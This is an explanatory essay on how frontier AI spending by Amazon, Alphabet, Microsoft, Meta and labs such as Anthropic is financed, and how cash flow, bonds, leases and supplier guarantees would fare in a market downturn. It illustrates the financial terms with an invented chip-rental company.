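# Can funding for frontier AI survive a market downturn?

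## Who pays for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. AI laboratories train these models. Some are independent companies, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Others are part of larger companies, such as Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, and Meta's own laboratory. Training a model and running it for users both take a very large amount of computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. The independent laboratories rent most of their compute from hyperscalers or neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the few companies that build and run data centres at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Neoclouds are smaller companies, such as CoreWeave, that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out.

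Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Customers' payments for AI do not yet cover spending on this scale, so the rest comes from the companies' older businesses, shareholders and lenders. A market downturn, meaning a large and lasting fall in share prices that usually makes credit more expensive or harder to get, would affect each source differently.

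### Where a customer's dollar goes

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering in October 2026, so figures for its part of the chain are now public. The company took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). About 48 cents of each dollar customers paid therefore went to the companies that supply its computing power, mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with SpaceX, a newer supplier. The other 52 cents had to cover salaries and all other expenses.

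The cloud company spends part of its 48 cents on electricity and staff, and needs the rest to pay for chips and buildings. It bought the chips before the customer's dollar arrived and will earn back their cost only over several years. In that same quarter, the four big hyperscalers spent roughly $170 billion on buildings and equipment, based on growth rates that the technology analyst Fitzgerald calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Anthropic's compute bill was about 3 percent of that. The comparison is loose because the equipment will serve many customers for years, but one leading laboratory's compute payments cover very little of the current construction.

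Money from other businesses and from investors covers much of the gap between what frontier AI earns and what it costs. Meta relies on advertising, which brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Amazon can draw on its retail business and Microsoft on its office software, but independent laboratories have no older business to fund them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, and its investors covered the difference. Close to half of those costs, more than OpenAI's entire revenue, went to Microsoft. These figures come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter that takes them from press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, not from a public filing.

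Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, have invested in it and also buy its models. Anthropic's contracts to rent compute are much firmer than its contracts with customers. It must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, Herrera notes, however much compute it uses, while its own customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) highlights this mismatch. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would be hurt first, and the cloud companies would be hurt once it could no longer pay them.

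### The financial terms, with an invented company

A small fictional company, Millbrook Compute, rents AI chips to customers. In its first year, customers pay it $100 million, and it spends $40 million on wages, electricity and rent. The remaining $60 million is its **operating cash flow**, the cash a business brings in from its operations before it buys long-lived assets. In the same year, Millbrook buys chips for $180 million. That purchase is **capital expenditure**, or capex, which also includes spending on buildings and power equipment. **Free cash flow** is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, so Millbrook's is $60 million minus $180 million, or −$120 million.

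Millbrook therefore needs $120 million from outside. It sells new shares for $50 million and borrows $70 million at 10 percent interest. The money from the shares is **equity**. The buyers now own part of the company and gain if it does well, but they cannot demand their money back. The loan is **debt**. From the second year Millbrook owes $7 million a year in interest, and eventually the $70 million itself, even if it loses its customers. If revenue dropped to $45 million, Millbrook would have $5 million left after its running costs and would owe the bank $7 million. It might not get through such a year, though a company that had sold only shares would.

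Millbrook's accounts would still show a profit at the end of the first year. The company expects to use the chips for six years, so its accountants deduct one sixth of their cost, $30 million, from each year's income as **depreciation**. Profit before tax is then 100 − 40 − 30, or $30 million, even though the company ran $120 million short of cash that year. Six years is a realistic estimate. Alphabet generally assumes a useful life of six years for its servers and networking equipment, and seven to 40 years for its data centres.

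Free cash flow is a better guide than profit to which companies can keep building. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $139.5 billion for 2025 and free cash flow of $11.2 billion, so about $128 billion went on property and equipment. In the twelve months to September 2026, free cash flow fell to minus $42.4 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026), although Amazon made a profit of $20.7 billion in the last quarter of that period.

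### Four companies and $720–740 billion

Large companies tell investors roughly how much they expect to spend in a year, and they revise this guidance each quarter. Fitzgerald collected the four hyperscalers' 2026 guidance, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) has the same ranges for October.

| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
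|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Together | over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon accounts for about 30 percent of the October total. Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors since it was founded, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Meta, the smallest spender of the four, plans to spend about that much in one year. A decision by any one of the four boards could therefore change the total more than the failure of most start-ups would. The boards have all been raising spending. The companies have said that it will rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion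 dollars is likely.

Not all of this money goes to AI. D'Innocenzio points out that Amazon's figure includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald counts for the company's third quarter. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimated that about 75 percent of the spending by the four companies and Oracle would go directly to AI infrastructure. If that share still holds, which is uncertain, roughly $550 billion of the October guidance would go to AI.

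Other published totals for the same year differ mostly in what they count, and some include more companies. Early in 2026, Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) included Oracle and put the total at about $690 billion, when the other four companies' combined guidance was a little over $640 billion.

Companies also do not all report finance leases in the same way. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase on credit. Meta (2026) includes the principal it pays on finance leases in its capital expenditure. *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, gives two figures for Microsoft in the quarter to September 2026, $39.4 billion in cash and $45.2 billion including leased equipment. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a July estimate by the data company FactSet of nearly $800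 billion for the hyperscalers, which included finance leases and customers' prepayments.

Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so the quarter from July to September 2026 is the first quarter of its fiscal 2027. The $170 billion in the table is for the calendar year. A figure for Microsoft's fiscal year covers different months from Amazon's, so the two can't be added without an adjustment.

Some data centre spending barely appears in these totals. Oracle expanded its cloud business quickly by putting equipment into other companies' buildings, which let it avoid the heavy capital expenditure of its rivals (S&P Global, 2025). Meta is doing something similar with data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will fund 20 percent of the cost and pay rent once they open in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are funding the remaining 80 percent, which will not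 appear in Meta's capital expenditure. The $720–740 billion is therefore a reasonable measure of what four companies plan to spend themselves, but an underestimate of what the world is spending on data centres.

### Share prices, spending and compute

Share prices can fall without companies cutting their spending, and companies can cut their spending without slowing the growth of compute. People who expect a crash to slow AI usually expect each of these steps to lead to the next.

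A low share price matters to a company mainly when it has to sell new shares. When one investor sells an Alphabet share to another, Alphabet's bank balance does not change. But a company that needs $50 million must issue 5 million shares if they trade at $10 and 10 million if they trade at $5, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company will receive the proceeds of the new shares it sells, but nothing from the shares that existing holders sell alongside them. A falling market is therefore much more dangerous for a laboratory that depends on share sales than for a company that pays for its chips out of advertising revenue. Hyperscalers are still exposed. Google announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*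 (2026), and unhappy shareholders can put pressure on managers even when the company needs no new money.

In late October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day and Amazon's fell about 7 percent in late trading, hours after both companies had confirmed their spending plans for the year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). This is weak evidence that they would keep spending after their shares fell, since they gave the guidance beforehand and boards revise budgets over months. Microsoft's case is more instructive. It lowered its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity, not because it was short of money, and its shares rose.

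A cut in spending doesn't necessarily shrink the world's stock of compute, because capital expenditure is what companies add in a year, while compute is everything they have installed so far. Suppose investors and lenders refuse Millbrook any new money in its second year. Its customers still pay it $100 million. After $40 million in running costs and $7 million in interest, it has $53 million left for chips, 71 percent less than it spent in its first year. The old chips still work, so at constant prices its stock of chips grows from $180 million to $233 million, or by 29 percent. With a second round of outside money, it could have bought another $180 million worth and doubled its stock.

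Compute doesn't rise or fall exactly in line with spending, because prices change too. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Meta cited higher costs for components and data centres when it raised its guidance in April 2026, so some of the increase in the table bought no additional compute. In a downturn, if several large buyers cut their orders together and chip prices fell, compute would drop by less than spending. The effect also depends on what a company cuts. Cancelling an order for processors reduces compute within months, while cancelling a building reduces it only from the date the building would have opened, perhaps years later. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the quarter to September went to short-lived assets, mainly processors.

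The growth of compute can also slow without a crash or any cut in spending. If Millbrook bought $180 million of chips every year, its stock of chips would grow by 100 percent in the second year, 50 percent in the third and 33 percent in the fourth, unless chips became cheaper or better. To grow at a constant percentage rate at constant prices, a company has to spend more each year than the year before. A downturn that only held the hyperscalers' budgets at their 2026 level would therefore slow the growth of compute.

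## What the hyperscalers can pay from their own cash flow

The best reason to expect AI funding to survive a downturn is that most of it comes from rich companies with other businesses. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can pay for their data centres with income from advertising, software and shopping, construction can continue even when lenders and shareholders refuse to fund it. In 2025 all four had cash left over after capital expenditure, but by autumn 2026 only Microsoft did.

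### The self-funding formula

A company that can raise no outside money can still spend this much on buildings and equipment:

**self-funded capex = operating cash flow − dividends and buybacks − debt due + cash drawn down**

Buybacks are a company's purchases of its own shares. Like dividends, they give cash to shareholders. Debt due is the debt a company must repay that year and would normally replace with new borrowing. Cash drawn down comes from savings, so the company can spend it only once.

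Millbrook Compute, the invented company, had $53 million left in its second year after running costs and interest. If it also has $20 million in the bank, must repay $15 million of its loan and pays no dividend, it can buy chips worth 53 − 15 + 20, or $58 million. That uses up its savings, so if the other figures stay the same, it can spend only $38 million on chips the following year.

Microsoft's operating cash flow covered its capital spending, dividends and buybacks in the quarter to September 2026. It spent $39.4 billion in cash on property and equipment and had free cash flow of $18.6 billion (罗, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%*), so its operating cash flow was about $58.0 billion. Dividends and buybacks took $10.2 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, which left $47.8 billion. Microsoft could therefore have spent $8.4 billion more on property and equipment without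 drawing on its savings, before repaying any debt due.

Two assumptions simplify the comparison of all four companies. First, a company suspends dividends and buybacks as soon as outside money stops. Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter anyway, and Amazon pays no dividend. Second, savings cover any debt due, so the last two terms cancel. Self-funded capex then equals operating cash flow. A company with savings to spare could put off cutting capex for a while, and one that insisted on paying its dividend would have to cut more.

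| Third quarter of 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Cut needed if outside money stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $42.1 billion (average quarter over the past year) | $75.9 billion | 45% |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | 18% |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | 6% |
| Microsoft | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | none |
| Together | $175.2 billion | $201.6 billion | 22% |

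The combined cut is larger than the gap between the two totals because Microsoft's surplus does not help the other three. If outside money had stopped in autumn 2026 and the companies' income had held up, their spending would have fallen by about a fifth, from about $202 billion a quarter to $157 billion, or roughly $626 billion a year. That is still far more than in 2025. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes an analyst at S&P Global's Visible Alpha who put the whole sector's capital expenditure that year at $404 billion.

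### Four different positions

Amazon relies on outside money the most. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the twelve months to September, 29 percent more than in the previous twelve. Its net purchases of property and equipment rose much faster, by $94.8 billion to $210.7 billion. Over the whole year, cutting those purchases by 20 percent would have brought them down to the level of operating cash flow. The table gives 45 percent because Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter alone. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that figure and says the company expects spending to rise significantly in 2027. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors that Amazon can fund the plan, which may well be true, but he said so while the company could still borrow.

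Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1 billion, its second consecutive negative quarter. Its operating cash flow fell by 13 percent from a year earlier, while its capital expenditure more than doubled. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that capital expenditure was 40 percent of revenue, up from 23 percent. It also exceeded the $39.2 billion operating income of Google Services, the division that contains Search and YouTube, by about $12.2 billion, so that division could no longer pay for the new investment by itself. Alphabet covered its free cash flow shortfall by selling $41.1 billion of bonds and shares, over four times the amount it needed to do so.

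The fourth quarter will be harder. Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to reach its guidance for the year. Its operating cash flow has averaged $42.4 billion a quarter in 2026, compared with about $52 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If Alphabet could raise no outside funding, it would have to cut its planned spending by between 17 and 42 percent, depending on which of these figures the coming quarter resembles. Its free cash flow over twelve months is still $19.7 billion, but it is positive only because that period includes the strong fourth quarter of 2025.

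Meta nearly broke even, with free cash flow of −$2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Gerut also reports that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, about three quarters of the company's quarterly operating cash flow. Meta plans to appeal, but the payment could push free cash flow further below zero.

Even Microsoft is less secure than one good quarter suggests. Its free cash flow fell by about 27 percent from a year earlier as its cash spending on equipment more than doubled. Its operating cash flow also swings widely. In the last quarter of 2025 it was $35.8 billion, less than the $37.5 billion of capital expenditure that Microsoft recorded, including finance leases, according to *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026). If cash flow had been that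 low in the third quarter of 2026 and payouts to shareholders had stayed the same, Microsoft could have paid for only about two thirds of what it spent that quarter. Still, *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) describes a widening divide between the biggest spenders, as rising costs push some of Microsoft's rivals towards the capital markets.

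### Fast growth in cloud income

The companies are spending this money on a business that has customers. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue grew by 103 percent in a year, to $30.7 billion, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Microsoft's Azure grew by 48 percent, to $33.2 billion, and Microsoft expects growth of 49–50 percent in the following quarter. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest of the three, had revenue of $46.0 billion. It grew by 39 percent, its fastest rate in nearly five years, and Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) gives its operating income as $17.8 billion, up 55 percent.

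This growth makes the spending easier to justify but does not yet cover it. Google Cloud earned $7.5 billion more in the quarter than a year earlier, while Alphabet's capital expenditure rose by $27.4 billion. Much of the new equipment had only just arrived or wasn't running yet, so it should bring in income later. However, some of Google Cloud's growth came from selling complete systems built around Google's own AI chips. Google earns money from each of those sales only once, whereas a chip it rents out brings in money for years.

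Customers have also signed contracts for future work worth $677 billion at Microsoft, $578 billion at AWS and $568 billion at Alphabet, about $1.8 trillion in all. These backlogs are a good sign of demand, with some weak spots. Microsoft's backlog barely grew from one quarter to the next, and its new commercial bookings fell 12 percent from a year earlier. Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake.

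### Why profits look healthy while cash runs out

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter when it fell $9.1 billion short of cash. The two figures differ mainly because of depreciation, as they did for Millbrook. Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from its income, mostly for purchases from earlier years.

When a company stops buying equipment, its cash flow recovers almost at once, but depreciation on the equipment it already owns keeps reducing its profit. Investors who watch only earnings would therefore notice both the strain and the recovery late.

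Gains and losses on investments distort profits even more. Alphabet owns parts of SpaceX and Anthropic, and when their estimated value rises, it records the increase as income, though it receives no cash. 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026) reports a gain of $99.0 billion on such holdings in the second quarter and a loss of $8.7 billion in the third. The gain helped lift second-quarter earnings to $9.11 a share, while free cash flow turned negative that quarter, as Kataria (2026) notes in *Alphabet postQ*. Third-quarter earnings were $2.12 a share. To pay a chip supplier with the investment gain, Alphabet would have had to sell some of its holdings, and a downturn would be a bad time to sell them.

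Day-to-day business can also tie up cash. Changes in inventory, unpaid bills and similar items added $3.8 billion to Alphabet's cash in the third quarter of 2025 but reduced it by $17.4 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Alphabet did not explain the increase, but it now sells AI hardware as well as renting it out, and a company has to pay for its inventory before customers do. Money spent on inventory lowers operating cash flow but does not count as capital expenditure, so the capex totals understate the cost of this kind of expansion.

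Profit can also look worse than the cash position. Meta's operating income fell by 37 percent, mainly because it deducted $10 billion at once for a settlement with state attorneys general, although it will pay the states over the next decade.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2029

Analysts expect the gap to widen before it closes. In the consensus forecasts that Murugaboopathy and Dogra used for the four companies and Oracle, annual operating cash flow rises by about $340 billion between 2025 and 2027, while annual capital expenditure rises by about $534 billion, or $1.57 for each extra dollar of operating cash flow.

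The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings published a longer forecast in August 2026, covering the same five companies and SpaceX. According to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026), S&P expects their capital expenditure to pass $1.3 trillion in 2027 and their free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027, recovering only by 2029. S&P assumes that AI investments gradually start to pay off, so that in 2028 revenue grows faster and capital expenditure grows more slowly. It also assumes that the companies can cover the shortfall until then with debt, new shares, leases and joint ventures. S&P lists weak demand and excess capacity among the risks.

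If S&P is right, these companies will need outside money most in 2026 and 2027, so a credit squeeze in those years would do much more damage than one in 2030.

Oracle's targets follow a similar schedule. Its capital expenditure was $55.7 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026, against operating cash flow of $32 billion, so without outside money it would have had to cut that spending by about 43 percent. 罗 reports that Oracle now expects free cash flow to turn positive in the first half of 2028 and to exceed $30 billion in the following fiscal year, when it also plans to spend less on equipment. This forecast is weak evidence that the money will arrive, though it does suggest that Oracle's managers feel they have to name a date.

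Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research, a London firm that analyses technology shares, estimated in September that the four largest hyperscalers would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses generate in cash (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). By that estimate, losing all outside money would cut the spending by about a third.

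The years covered by Arete's estimate are unclear. The four companies plan to spend over $700 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald's figure of $1 trillion for 2027 would leave almost none of the $1.8 trillion for 2028. Their operating cash flow is about $700 billion a year, so three years would bring in over $2 trillion, not the $1.2 trillion that Arete's figures imply. The estimate fits better if it covers only 2027 and 2028, at about $900 billion of spending and $600 billion of cash a year. Arete may also be excluding cash from AI.

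All these forecasts could be badly wrong. Between January and July, analysts' estimates of the five companies' 2026 capital expenditure rose by about half, from about $485 billion to about $730 billion. With estimates changing that much within a year, the 2029 recovery date is little more than a reasonable guess.

### Contracts that limit a cut

Much of the spending is already under contract, but the cuts in the table assume that a company is free to make them. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's commitments at $1.08 trillion, stretching past 2031. Alphabet has agreed to buy $924.4 billion of goods and services and to take on $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases in future years. It has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of what other companies owe on data centres and power equipment. These three amounts add up to more than $1.08 trillion, so that total must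 leave something out.

Even so, $1.08 trillion is about six years of Alphabet's operating cash flow at the current rate, and nearly twice what customers have promised to pay the company. The total includes electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, so not all of it is future capital expenditure.

When contracts fix part of a budget, any cut falls more heavily on the rest. Suppose a company has a budget of $200 billion and contracts fix 60 percent of it. To save 20 percent, or $40 billion, it must halve the $80 billion it can still change. If it needs to save more than $80 billion, it has to break contracts, pay to get out of them or persuade suppliers to wait. Suppliers often agree, because keeping a large customer that pays late is worth more to them than suing it.

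Commitments therefore protect AI spending for a time but make the companies more fragile. In the first months of a credit squeeze, Alphabet would probably keep taking deliveries and pay for them out of savings. The guarantees are the most awkward commitments because Alphabet pays on them only if the tenants of those data centres can't, which is most likely when AI companies are already short of money.

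### What a recession would do to the cash

The calculations so far depend on the older businesses continuing to earn, but a recession could reduce those earnings. Advertising is the weak point for Meta and Alphabet, because companies can cut advertising budgets quickly, while most of the costs of running a search engine or a social network stay the same even when revenue falls.

Meta earned $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter, when business was excellent. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that Meta showed 10 percent more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14 percent more for each. If advertising revenue fell by 10 percent and costs did not change, Meta would take in $6.3 billion less a quarter, and its operating cash flow would drop by 19 percent. To manage without outside money, it would have to cut capital spending by 24 percent instead of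 6 percent. Alphabet earned $82.0 billion from advertising and passes about a fifth of that on to partners that send it traffic. The same 10 percent fall would cost it about $6.6 billion and raise its required cut from 18 to about 31 percent. Lower tax bills would slightly reduce the effect on both companies.

American internet advertising fell by about 12 percent in 2001 and 16 percent in 2002, during the dotcom bust. It has not fallen by as much as 10 percent in any year since. In 2009, after the financial crisis, it shrank by only about 3 percent, while advertising as a whole fell by more than a tenth. But online advertising was a young industry then, still taking customers from newspapers and television. It is now most of the market, so the 2009 fall in total advertising may be the better guide to how much it would shrink in another downturn.

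Google's behaviour in that recession shows the risk of relying on the formula too much. Its revenue grew by about 9 percent in 2009 and its operating cash flow rose too, yet it chose to cut capital expenditure from $2.4 billion to $0.8 billion. Self-funded capex is the most a company can spend, and a board that expects weak demand may approve far less.

The downturn of 2022 was milder. The United States had no official recession, but interest rates rose quickly and advertisers became cautious. Meta's revenue fell by 1 percent and its operating cash flow by about 12 percent, partly because new privacy rules on Apple's phones had made its ads less effective. Meta still raised capital expenditure from $19 billion to $32 billion that year, then cut it to $28 billion in 2023. Amazon reduced its purchases of property and equipment by about 17 percent in 2023, mostly by building fewer warehouses.

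Cloud revenue held up better in that period. AWS's growth slowed from 37 percent in early 2022 to 12 percent by mid-2023 as customers looked for savings, but its revenue never fell. A similar slowdown would hurt more now, because the companies are building for much faster growth. Jassy expects AWS to grow by over 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. From today's annual rate of $184 billion, two years of 40 percent growth would bring AWS's revenue to about $361 billion a year. Two years of 20 percent growth would bring it to about $265 billion, which is $96 billion less, and Amazon would already have paid for much of the equipment meant to earn the difference.

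## Borrowed money: bonds, private loans, leases and supplier guarantees

In the third quarter of 2026, the four big hyperscalers could have paid for about four fifths of their capital expenditure from their cash flow. Borrowing pays for much of the rest and for most of what neoclouds such as CoreWeave build. If the customer who rents the compute stops paying, who loses money depends on the form of the borrowing.

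### Five kinds of borrowing

A **corporate bond** is a loan that a company divides into small pieces and sells to investors such as pension funds. The company pays interest every year and repays the whole sum on a fixed date. Investors can sell the bond to one another, and its yield is the yearly return a buyer would get at the current price. When investors doubt the company, the price falls and the yield rises. The yield is roughly the interest rate the company would have to pay to borrow more. The credit spread is the gap between that yield and the yield of a government bond of the same length. If Alphabet builds a data centre with money from bonds and the tenant stops paying, Alphabet's shareholders bear the loss, and the bondholders lose money only if Alphabet itself can't pay.

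Few neoclouds can borrow cheaply without collateral, so they take out **loans secured on chips**, and usually on the chips' rental contract too. If the tenant stops paying, the neocloud loses the money it put in, and the lender takes the chips and bears any loss that remains after selling them. Many of these loans come from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* cites expectations that private credit will supply over $1 trillion of AI debt.

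A hyperscaler can also have a **separate company** own the data centre. Meta will rent Hyperion, its $27 billion site in Louisiana, from a new company that is 80 percent owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The new company's bonds had an A+ rating and yielded 6.58 percent, and none of the debt appears on Meta's balance sheet, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If Meta stopped paying rent, the new company's owners would lose money first and its bondholders next. However, Meta has promised to cover part of any fall in the site's value, up to a limit, if it leaves during the first 16 years.

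A tenant on a **long lease** owes rent for ten or fifteen years, even if it has no customers of its own. If the tenant fails, the landlord and the landlord's lenders bear the loss. Under American accounting rules, a lease becomes a liability only when the tenant can start using the building, so leases on unfinished data centres do not yet count as debt.

Finally, a supplier can give a **guarantee**. A chip maker may promise to pay the rent if the tenant doesn't, or promise the lender that the chips will still be worth a stated amount on a stated date. If the tenant defaults or the chips are worth less than promised, the supplier bears the loss, up to an agreed limit. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report found that makers of AI chips often guarantee resale values (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*).

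Leases and guarantees have become larger than ordinary debt. The Federal Reserve finds $3 trillion of these commitments at seven technology companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*), while ordinary debt at seven such companies was just over $800 billion. The European Central Bank (ECB) counts more than $4 trillion of commitments, but for eight companies, including Anthropic. The Bank of England estimates just over $4 trillion for the hyperscalers, but its figure includes ordinary debt.

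These totals can overstate the financial strain on the companies. The Federal Reserve's figure generally counts future payments at face value, so a promise to pay $1 million in 2041 counts as $1 million, even though $417,000 invested today at 6 percent would cover it. Many of the payments are for electricity, chips and buildings that the companies would want anyway. Those payments become a burden if demand falls short and the companies still have to make them.

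### A loan on $100 million of chips

Suppose Millbrook Compute finds a tenant who will rent $100 million of new chips for four years at $42 million a year. Electricity, staff and space cost Millbrook $10 million a year, which leaves $32 million. A lender provides $80 million at 10 percent interest, and Millbrook pays the other $20 million.

Millbrook repays the loan in four equal yearly payments of $25.2 million. In the first year, $8 million of the payment is interest and the rest reduces the loan. By the fourth year, only $2.3 million is interest. Lenders judge the safety of such a loan mainly by comparing income with payments:

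**coverage ratio = (rent − running costs) ÷ (interest + repayment)**

Millbrook's ratio is 32 ÷ 25.2, or 1.27. Below 1, it can't make its payments from the rent. The ratio falls when the interest rate rises or the rent drops:

| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Rent of $42 million | Rent 10% lower | Rent 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25.2 million | 1.27 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| 13% | $26.9 million | 1.19 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
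| 16% | $28.6 million | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Millbrook survives either a rise in its interest rate from 10 to 16 percent or a 10 percent fall in rent, but if both happen, it runs about $0.8 million short every year. The fall in rent is the bigger danger. It costs Millbrook $4.2 million a year, because running costs stay the same. Quick repayment of the loan limits the cost of the higher interest rate to $3.4 million a year.

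If the tenant leaves two years into the 10 percent loan, Millbrook still owes $43.8 million. The lender loses nothing if it can sell the chips for $50 million, but it loses $13.8 million if newer chips have pushed the price down to $30 million. If the chip maker had guaranteed a value of $40 million, it would pay the lender the $10 million difference, reducing the loss to $3.8 million. Rents and resale prices would probably fall together, so the chips would be worth least when the lender needed to sell them.

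### Why refinancing dates matter

Millbrook could instead borrow the $80 million with a two-year bond at 10 percent interest, with the full principal due at the end. Its yearly payments would drop to $8 million and its coverage ratio would rise to 4. The debt would look much safer, and Millbrook would have $24 million a year to spare, which it might spend on chips for another customer.

After two years, however, Millbrook owes the full $80 million. The tenant's contract has two years left and will bring in $32 million a year after running costs. That income can repay a new loan of $55.5 million at 10 percent interest, but only $51.4 million at 16 percent. A confident lender might still provide $80 million, expecting the tenant to renew. If lenders were nervous, Millbrook would have to find $25 million to $29 million elsewhere or default, even though its tenant had never missed a payment.

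If a company's loans have fixed rates, a rise in interest rates increases its borrowing costs only when it takes out a new loan, either to build more or to repay an old one. A neocloud with no large repayments until 2031 could stop growing and wait out a two-year credit squeeze, but one with a large bond due during the squeeze might fail. According to 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*, Morgan Stanley sees faster repayment as an advantage of chip loans, although few are available on public markets so far.

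### Credit tightened in 2026

Borrowing became more expensive for almost everyone in 2026. Rising energy prices pushed up inflation, and major central banks raised interest rates in response, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). By early autumn, the US government was paying more than 5 percent to borrow for ten years.

Worldwide issuance of AI-related debt then fell 80 percent, from $113 billion in June to about $23 billion in September. Both amounts come from Morgan Stanley research that 高 summarises, and *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026) gives the same ones. AI companies issued no investment-grade bonds (those in the safer half of the rating scale) in the American market in September.

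Morgan Stanley called this a pause, not a retreat. Companies had borrowed heavily before the summer, local opposition and power shortages were delaying data centres, and higher interest rates forced some projects to renegotiate their terms. The bank expected borrowing to pick up in the fourth quarter, but not to the pace of early 2026. Morgan Stanley makes money from arranging bond sales, so its optimism warrants some caution.

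The September figures partly support the bank's view. About $14 billion of the $23 billion came from riskier borrowers, mostly a $10 billion bond issue by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Amazon also sold £4.25 billion of bonds in Britain. If lenders had simply been avoiding risk, the riskier borrowers should have been the first to lose funding. The strongest companies had already raised a great deal of money and could wait.

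Lenders had still become more selective about AI. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reports that buyers were cautious about AI companies' bonds but eager for those of banks and industrial firms in the same month. Higher interest rates alone would not explain that split. In Baird-Remba's *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (2026), credit strategists complain that AI companies plan to keep borrowing for years and give investors little warning of new sales. *Rising financing costs bite into markets* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, likewise finds that costs rose most for lower-rated borrowers and some borrowers linked to AI.

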